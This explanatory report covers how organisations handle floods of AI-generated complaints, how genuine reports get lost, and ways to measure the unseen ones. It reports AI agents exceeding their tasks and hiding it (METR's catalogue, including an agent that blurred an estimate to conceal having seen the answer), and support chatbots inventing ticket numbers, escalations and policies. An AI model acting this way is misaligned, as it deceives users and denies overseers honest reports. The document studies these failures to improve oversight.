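In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The New York attorney general's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that submitted 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million opposing repeal under invented names.

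At a minute each, reading all the comments would take one person about 180 years of full-time work. An agency that only needs to know what the arguments are can skip most of that reading by using software to group copies of the same message and having staff read one from each group. In 2017, the data scientist Jeff Kao found 1.3 million comments that came from a single template with synonyms swapped in, which he could identify by their shared sentence structure.

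A language model can write a million comments that don't share a template, but software can still group them by meaning. In the earlier example, suppose all 1,800 extra reports are about a new icon. The software groups them together, and the team reads only 20 of them, which leaves time to read all 150 of the other reports and find the five severe ones. This works better than the filter because nobody has to decide whether the icon complaints are worthless.

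Grouping reports works less well when they cover many subjects, as those from an AI scan of a whole program do. It can also hide a serious problem when a user writes three paragraphs about an icon and mentions in the last line that a folder has disappeared. Software that checks each report for signs of serious harm before grouping it would catch some of these problems.

Grouping also can't show how many people hold a view. The FCC was not obliged to count comments like votes, so the fakes did limited damage to its understanding of the arguments, but much more to any claim about what the public wanted. An AI company that counts complaints to decide which fault to fix first depends on the count in a way the FCC did not.

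### What each limit costs genuine reporters

Writing a complaint used to take effort, which kept numbers down without anyone planning it. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) warns against bringing back this hidden rationing in a new form. Stenberg made a similar point at a conference, saying that every way of limiting reports also makes it harder to send a good one.

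Forms with fixed questions make reports quicker to read and easier for software to compare. But they turn away people whose problem doesn't fit the questions, who are the most likely to have found something new. A form that asks for the date, the version and what happened, and ends with a free-text box, would exclude fewer people. There is little evidence that forms reduce floods. Flooded services mostly accept free text, but free text is also where officials can recognise AI writing. Questions that rely on honesty, such as whether the sender used AI, failed at curl within a few reports.

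**Length limits.** British organisations are still considering word limits on complaints, so there are no results yet. A limit would prevent 200-page complaints, and people can use a chatbot to shorten a text as easily as to lengthen one. But it could hurt people with long, tangled cases, such as months of harmful conversations with a chatbot, and people who don't know which details matter. A company can avoid most of this harm by limiting only the part staff read first. Stenberg wants a brief opening paragraph in the reporter's own words, followed by the full report for anyone who needs it.

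**Fees.** English courts charge £35 for claims of up to £300, rising to £10,000 for claims over £200,000, and National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* suggests that such fees can filter out weak cases. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for information requests for the same reason. However, Schmitz and colleagues list Britain's online money claims among the more serious floods they found, so court fees may have limited the increase but didn't prevent it.

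Fees turn away people with little money and people who aren't sure they are right, which describes most users who suspect an AI system of something. The curl project refused to charge a fee, partly because it would have put off some people who would have reported real flaws, and partly because handling international payments and refunds takes work. A small fee would also have been a weak deterrent while curl still paid rewards. Someone with a one-in-thirty chance of winning $500 would make about $17 per attempt on average, so a $10 fee would still leave a profit.

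A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested a $10 deposit and a $20 reward for each report that turns out to be real. That is kinder to people who are right, but it lets the company decide who gets their money back. If a support agent wrongly closed a ticket as "user error", the user would also lose the deposit.

**Rate limits** cap the number of reports each person can send. In October, curl cut the number of proposed code changes a contributor can have open at once to two. How well a cap works depends on how many people send the worthless reports. If 20 people send the 1,800 worthless reports, a limit of five a day cuts them to 100. The team then receives 250 reports in all and finds four of the five severe ones without any filter. If 1,800 people send one each, the limit changes nothing. Rate limits also don't make reports shorter, and people can get around them by opening extra accounts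 unless the company checks identity.

A limit on reports per sender hurts genuine reporters who send many, such as a hospital administrator who passes on problems from 40 wards or a charity that writes on behalf of people who can't. An overseer could give known organisations a higher limit, but only a few of them, since Anthropic's 45 findings show that a trustworthy sender can also send too many reports.

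**Sorting by AI.** In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded with AI tools, usually for a single step such as summarising public comments or detecting forged medical certificates. They think such tools will probably work and can scale with demand, but they report no figures for how many genuine requests the tools mishandle. The filter in the worked example loses 10% of genuine reports. A filter trained on past reports will probably do worst on unusual problems, short messages and less common languages.

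The filter should also look at something that a language model can't easily improve, such as a session record, because good prose is no longer evidence of a careful reporter. If the assistant attaches the record automatically when the user agrees, software can check whether the session contains a command that deleted anything, and the user doesn't have to write well or understand what went wrong. curl does something similar for proposed code changes, which have to pass about 200 automatic tests before anyone spends time on them. In January, Stenberg considered these changes much less of a problem than security reports. Some users can't or won't share a session, such as employees handling confidential files, so reports without a record should go to the back of the queue rather than be discarded.

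**Reading a random sample.** Choosing reports at random gives each one the same chance of being read, however persuasively it is written. This finds only 0.5 severe reports a day, far too few to rely on, but it is useful for checking the other defences. Suppose the team uses 20 of its 200 daily reads on reports that the filter rejected. The filter rejects 15 genuine reports and 1,710 worthless ones a day, so the team will find a genuine one about every six days. After three months it will have roughly 15 mistakes to study, enough to notice if most of them are in Portuguese.

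Reading these 20 rejected reports lowers the team's daily catch from 4 severe reports to 3.6, because the places would otherwise go to reports that passed the filter. That loss is worth accepting for a few months after any change to the filter, and a smaller sample would be enough after that. The team could also have used the sample to notice when the worthless reports became more convincing. More of them would pass the filter, so the number of rejected reports would fall from 1,725 a day to 915, and the share of genuine reports among them would nearly double.

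## Reports that are never made, delivered or believed

Suppression, the loss of true reports, is harder to notice than a flood of reports because it leaves nothing to inspect. If a company's report form breaks, complaints fall, and on a chart the drop looks the same as an improvement in the product.

How much a week without reports proves depends on how sure the company is that its reporting channel works. Suppose an update has a 20% chance of containing a fault that deletes folders, and that a working channel would receive about four reports of the fault a week. If a week passes with no reports, the chance of a fault falls to about 3% if the company is 90% sure that its channel works, but only to about 11% if it is 50% sure. This is because a broken channel would produce no reports even if the fault were real, while a working one would receive none in less than 2% of such weeks.

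### Faults that users never see

Some users don't complain because the system misled them about what it did. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has catalogued 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their user's intention (*Documented AI Agent Incidents*). It scores each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Deception includes lying to users, discouraging them from looking into a falsehood and erasing evidence, according to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026).

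Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even if they had looked more closely. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter from the advocacy group Secure AI Now, describes an agent that accidentally saw the right answer to its problem, then widened the margin of error on its own estimate so that the result wouldn't look "implausibly tight". Anyone who received that estimate would have had no reason to complain. According to the newsletter, METR does not conclude that such agents are plotting or have coherent long-term goals.

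The figure of 25 out of 44 can't serve as a rate. METR picked 18 of the incidents from more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests because they were the most interesting. Another 21 came from the safety documents that Anthropic publishes with its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. A company that publishes more therefore has more entries, a problem that *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) also acknowledges in its own collection. METR says it can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

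None of the agents disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if someone had used it. But monitoring often covers only part of a system's activity. *Deviant Machines* (2026) borrows the criminologists' term "dark figure", for crimes that never enter the statistics, and lists examples from AI companies. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of the samples in the runs behind two cases it reported, and Anthropic's first scan for a set of four incidents missed one.

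An earlier section suggested that the hypothetical assistant list what it deleted after each clean-up. That list should come from the computer's file system, because a model that misdescribes its work could also do so in the list.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Users who notice a fault may decide that reporting it isn't worth the trouble. Techopedia cites a survey by the research firm Cavell in which 45% of respondents said they had ignored a problem with a product or service to avoid dealing with customer service.

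In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one applied to a given flaw, and ordinary users are unlikely to do better. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

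People may also not report a flaw because they fear losing their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had already suspended some researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. In response, others chose safer topics or told only close colleagues what they had found. These observations come from informal discussions among researchers who wanted more protection, so they show that the fear was real but not how many reports it prevented.

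Ordinary users face a similar problem when the conversation they want to report breaks the rules. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death. PolitiFact reports that OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing among other things that he had broken its terms, which prohibit using the chatbot for "suicide" or "self-harm". OpenAI was defending itself against a legal claim, not addressing people who send reports, but someone who reads its argument might hesitate to send the company a similar conversation.

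A company could reassure such users by promising not to penalise them for anything in a conversation they report. It could limit the promise to that conversation and exclude threats to others, to stop people from using it as cover for abuse.

### Protection for outsiders and staff

In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer bring criminal charges over good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy doesn't stop a company from closing an outside tester's account, and it is unclear how far it covers research on flaws that aren't about security, such as a chatbot that encourages delusions. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of general-purpose models offered outside testers comprehensive protection.

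In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard promise of protection that companies can make to people who test their AI systems in good faith. CyberScoop describes it as an attempt to extend the Justice Department's approach to AI safety. It protects testers only from companies that choose to adopt it.

Staff have stronger rights, at least in Europe. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to the providers that the EU's AI Office supervises. They can answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether the case falls within its remit, and reports on its actions within three months, or six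 in exceptional cases. EU law against retaliation has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

Ordinary users can't use the tool, which PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes as the only one of the office's three routes that allows anonymity.

California's SB 53, the law behind the state's incident portal, protects employees of frontier developers whose work concerns critical safety incidents. There is no federal equivalent yet. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which senators introduced in May 2025, was still a bill in July 2026. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out outside evaluators hired to test a developer's models, and employees who report breaches of state AI law. The *Great American Artificial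 Intelligence Act of 2026* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026), a discussion draft from June, also has a section against retaliation.

These laws protect people from losing their jobs, but a user who reports a fault and then loses an account with years of work in it would have to rely on the company's own appeals process.

### Support bots that only pretend to pass on complaints

In April 2026 KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reported on Daniel Fisk Bennett, who needed to change the name on his Facebook page to get paid. He spent days exchanging messages with Meta's AI support agent. When he asked whether it was really escalating his case, it said yes and gave him a case number. He later asked whether it had made the ticket up, and it answered, "I generated a fake Case ID to play along."

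The confession is weak evidence by itself, because a chatbot that can invent a ticket can also invent an admission, especially when asked a leading question. However, the problem went unsolved for about a month, until the station was interviewing him about it. Meta did not respond to the station's requests for comment over ten days.

The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, is better documented. Over 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes what Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found in the transcript. After Brooks realised that the chatbot had been feeding his delusions, it falsely told him that it had marked the conversation "for human review as a high-severity incident". Adler had worked at OpenAI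 for four years, yet he found the claim convincing enough to ask the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

Grok's invented review queues, described in an earlier section, are a third case. A fault can also go unreported when a bot explains it away. In April 2025, some Cursor users found that the program logged them out when they switched computers. The company's AI support agent told them this was a new policy, so anyone who believed it had no reason to report a bug. No such policy existed, and Cursor apologised after angry users spread the story online.

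None of this shows that the companies meant to suppress complaints. Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that chatbots learn to satisfy people, and that a made-up ticket number does that. A company that wanted to bury complaints would also be unlikely to design a bot that admits to inventing the ticket.

The companies choose how to measure their support, though. Small (2026), in *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots*, argues that companies end up trapping customers in loops when they judge a bot by how many people it keeps away from staff. Suppose 1,000 people contact support and the bot passes 200 of them to a person. The company records that the bot handled 80% of cases, but if 300 of the other 800 gave up, the bot solved only 50%.

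Some of the people who give up complain elsewhere. According to KRCU's *Consumer Handbook*, complaints mentioning AI or automation to the Better Business Bureau, a North American organisation that collects complaints about companies, rose 51%, from 22,351 in 2023 to 33,809 in 2025. These complaints cover many problems besides blocked support, and many more companies were using such tools by 2025, so the rise doesn't show that the average bot got worse.

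OpenAI also starts people who ask for help with a virtual assistant, and a human may join if it can't resolve the problem, according to OpenAI's *How can I contact support?*. The business customer who wrote *How do you contact support to report a bug?* on OpenAI's forum found most routes circular, and asked why ChatGPT couldn't submit its own bug reports.

A chatbot with a working tool for filing reports doesn't need to pretend to file them. If it has no such tool, its instructions can tell it to say so and link to the reporting form. Users should also be able to look up their ticket number on a page outside the chat. The company can check for invented tickets by searching its records for conversations in which the chatbot promised to escalate something, then counting how many have a matching ticket.

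### Reports that staff don't believe

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing the harm to his mental health and quoting the conversations. Adler found their replies largely generic or misdirected. The staff gave advice on personalisation settings and didn't pass the case to the safety team. According to Adler, OpenAI already had software that could detect when ChatGPT was agreeing excessively in such conversations, but nobody had connected it to the rest of the company's safety work. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Brooks is suing the company, and in his *Amended Complaint* (2025) he says he used ChatGPT for work for nearly two years before the trouble began.

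In *OpenAI`s Human Review Does Not Pass the Turing Test*, a post on the company's forum, a developer describes reproducing a fault in a second browser and sending in the evidence. Support responded by suggesting an incognito window. This is one customer's account, but the experience will be familiar to most people who have dealt with a support desk.

Support staff have good reasons to doubt reports. Suppose that out of 100 complaints to the invented company about missing files, 95 were caused by users moving the files themselves or by a faulty backup program. An agent who closes every ticket as "user error" will be right 95% of the time but miss all five real faults. An automatic check of the session records would distinguish most of those five from the other 95.

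Closing tickets as duplicates can spread one agent's mistake. Engineers need only one ticket for each fault, so it makes sense to attach later reports to the first. But if an agent has wrongly closed the first as user error, the later ones may be closed with it. If agents misjudge a genuine report 30% of the time and judge each of the week's four reports about deleted folders independently, the chance that they dismiss all four is less than 1%. If the last three follow the first, the chance is 30%. A new duplicate should therefore reopen the old decision, and the company should keep counting duplicates.

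The company also gains when it dismisses a complaint, because it doesn't have to fix or disclose a problem that it blames on the user. In medicine this has led to deception. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the side effects they reported to regulators, one of them involving the weight-loss drug dexfenfluramine. Nothing in the Brooks case or the forum posts suggests such deception, but OpenAI's decision to overrule its uneasy testers in April 2025 shows that honest managers can also give too much weight to the evidence they prefer. A company can reduce the temptation by having someone outside the product team review any severe report before anyone closes it.

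Fake reports make true ones harder to believe. After a company catches a rival inventing reports of lost folders, the next programmer who loses one will have more trouble convincing staff. Somebody who wanted to protect a faulty product could even send obvious fakes about a real fault so that staff dismiss the true reports too.

### Sending test reports

The most direct way to test a reporting channel is to send reports through it and see what happens. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this on X, where they posted 50 AI-generated nude images of people who don't exist. They reported 25 as non-consensual nudity under X's own policy and 25 as copyright infringement, which US law requires platforms to act on promptly.

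X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours. After three weeks it had removed none of the 25 in the other group, and the researchers had received no response. Since the images were of the same kind, the reporting channel almost certainly caused the difference. With so few reports, though, a true success rate of up to about 11% could still produce no removals. The researchers also deliberately kept the audience for their posts small, and X might have acted faster on images that more people had seen. They called for a federal law on such images, and Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025.

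A company can follow each test report through every step, while outsiders can see only whether it responds. The invented company could send 30 test reports a month. Some should be polite and some furious, some should mention the lost folder only in the last line, and some should be in Tamil. Engineers could first run the faulty version in a test account so that the session record contains the deletion command. The agents shouldn't know which reports are tests. Staff should subtract the tests from the weekly counts so that they don't set off an alarm.

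If 15 of the 30 reports reach the right team, the true rate is probably between about 32% and 68%. That range is wide, but it is enough to tell a healthy channel from a broken one. Smaller groups can reveal a total failure. If half of the English reports get through and Tamil reports have the same success rate, the chance that none of ten Tamil reports get through is about one in a thousand.

### Estimating how many cases nobody saw

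Comparing two separate channels gives a rough idea of what both missed. Suppose 60 people report a lost folder to the company, 40 describe one on a public forum, and 8 appear in both places. Together the channels show 92 different cases. Of the 40 people on the forum, 8 had also written to the company, so the company seems to hear of about one case in five. If its 60 reports are a fifth of the total, there were about 300 cases:

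total ≈ (first list × second list) ÷ number on both = 60 × 40 ÷ 8 = 300

The answer is uncertain because so few cases are on both lists. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version of this method adjusted for small numbers, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. Here it gives 277, with a 95% range of roughly 140 to 420. The company can be fairly confident that it hasn't seen every case, but it can't tell whether it has missed 50 or 300.

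The method can work well with good records. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) tested it on deaths at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national register of causes of death 141, with 98 in both, which gives an estimate of 246. The researchers also found 246 deaths when they combined four registers. The exact match was partly luck, since pairing the inspectorate with the compensation register gave an estimate of 265. The check would miss any death absent from all four registers.

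Norway gives every permanent resident an identification number, so the researchers could match the records reliably. Reports about AI seldom have anything like it, and matching is only one of the things that can go wrong. In this table the true number of lost folders is always 300:

| What goes wrong | First list | Second list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 8 | 300 |
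| Staff fail to match half of the shared cases | 60 | 40 | 4 | 600 |
| Someone sends the company 20 fake reports | 80 | 40 | 8 | 400 |
| People who write to the company are also keener to post | 60 | 40 | 16 | 150 |

The last error is likely, because somebody angry enough to write to support is often angry enough to post. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate can also come out too high, if being on one list makes a case less likely to be on the other. That could happen if the company's staff solved people's problems and left them nothing to post about. The review recommends using at least three lists, because two can't show whether they depend on each other.

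The estimate also goes wrong when some cases are much easier to see than others, even if the lists are otherwise independent. Suppose 1,000 people lose files, 100 of them important ones. If each channel receives reports from 30% of those 100 people and 3% of the other 900, each list has 57 cases, an average of 9.8 people appear on both, and the estimate is about 330. The estimate is too low because people who lost important files make up most of the overlap. People who never notice a loss cannot appear on either list, so the estimate leaves them out however good the records are.

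Two public incident databases would be a poor pair for estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between lists. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that such databases rely on media coverage. The same news story therefore puts a case on both lists, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built, has six required questions and can send one report to several developers, agencies and databases at once. Users can also download a copy to prove later what they wrote. This should reduce the number of lost reports, though the researchers haven't yet measured whether it does. But if one click sends a case to every database, overseers can't use that case to tell how many each database would have found separately. They would need to record which reports came through the tool and leave them out when comparing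 databases.

### Publishing the counts

Outsiders can't make such comparisons unless companies publish how many reports they receive. Useful figures would also include how many reports staff read, how many they closed as user error or duplicates, and how many of those closures they later reversed. If a company closed 70% of its reports as user error while its rivals closed 30%, it would have to explain why.

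A company can also watch for unexpected drops in its own report counts. The invented company receives an average of 40 reports of file problems a week, so an alarm set three standard deviations below that average would go off at 21 or fewer. If half of its forms failed, the average would fall to 20, and the alarm would go off in about 64% of weeks. This wouldn't work for deleted folders, because a week without any reports of them is normal.

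Published totals can also make the wrong company look bad, since an easier form brings in more complaints. The remedy is to publish, beside the total, the share of test reports that got through, preferably from tests run by an outsider. If one company receives 100 reports and 80% of test reports get through, users probably sent it about 125. If its rival receives 50 and only 20% get through, users probably sent the rival about 250.
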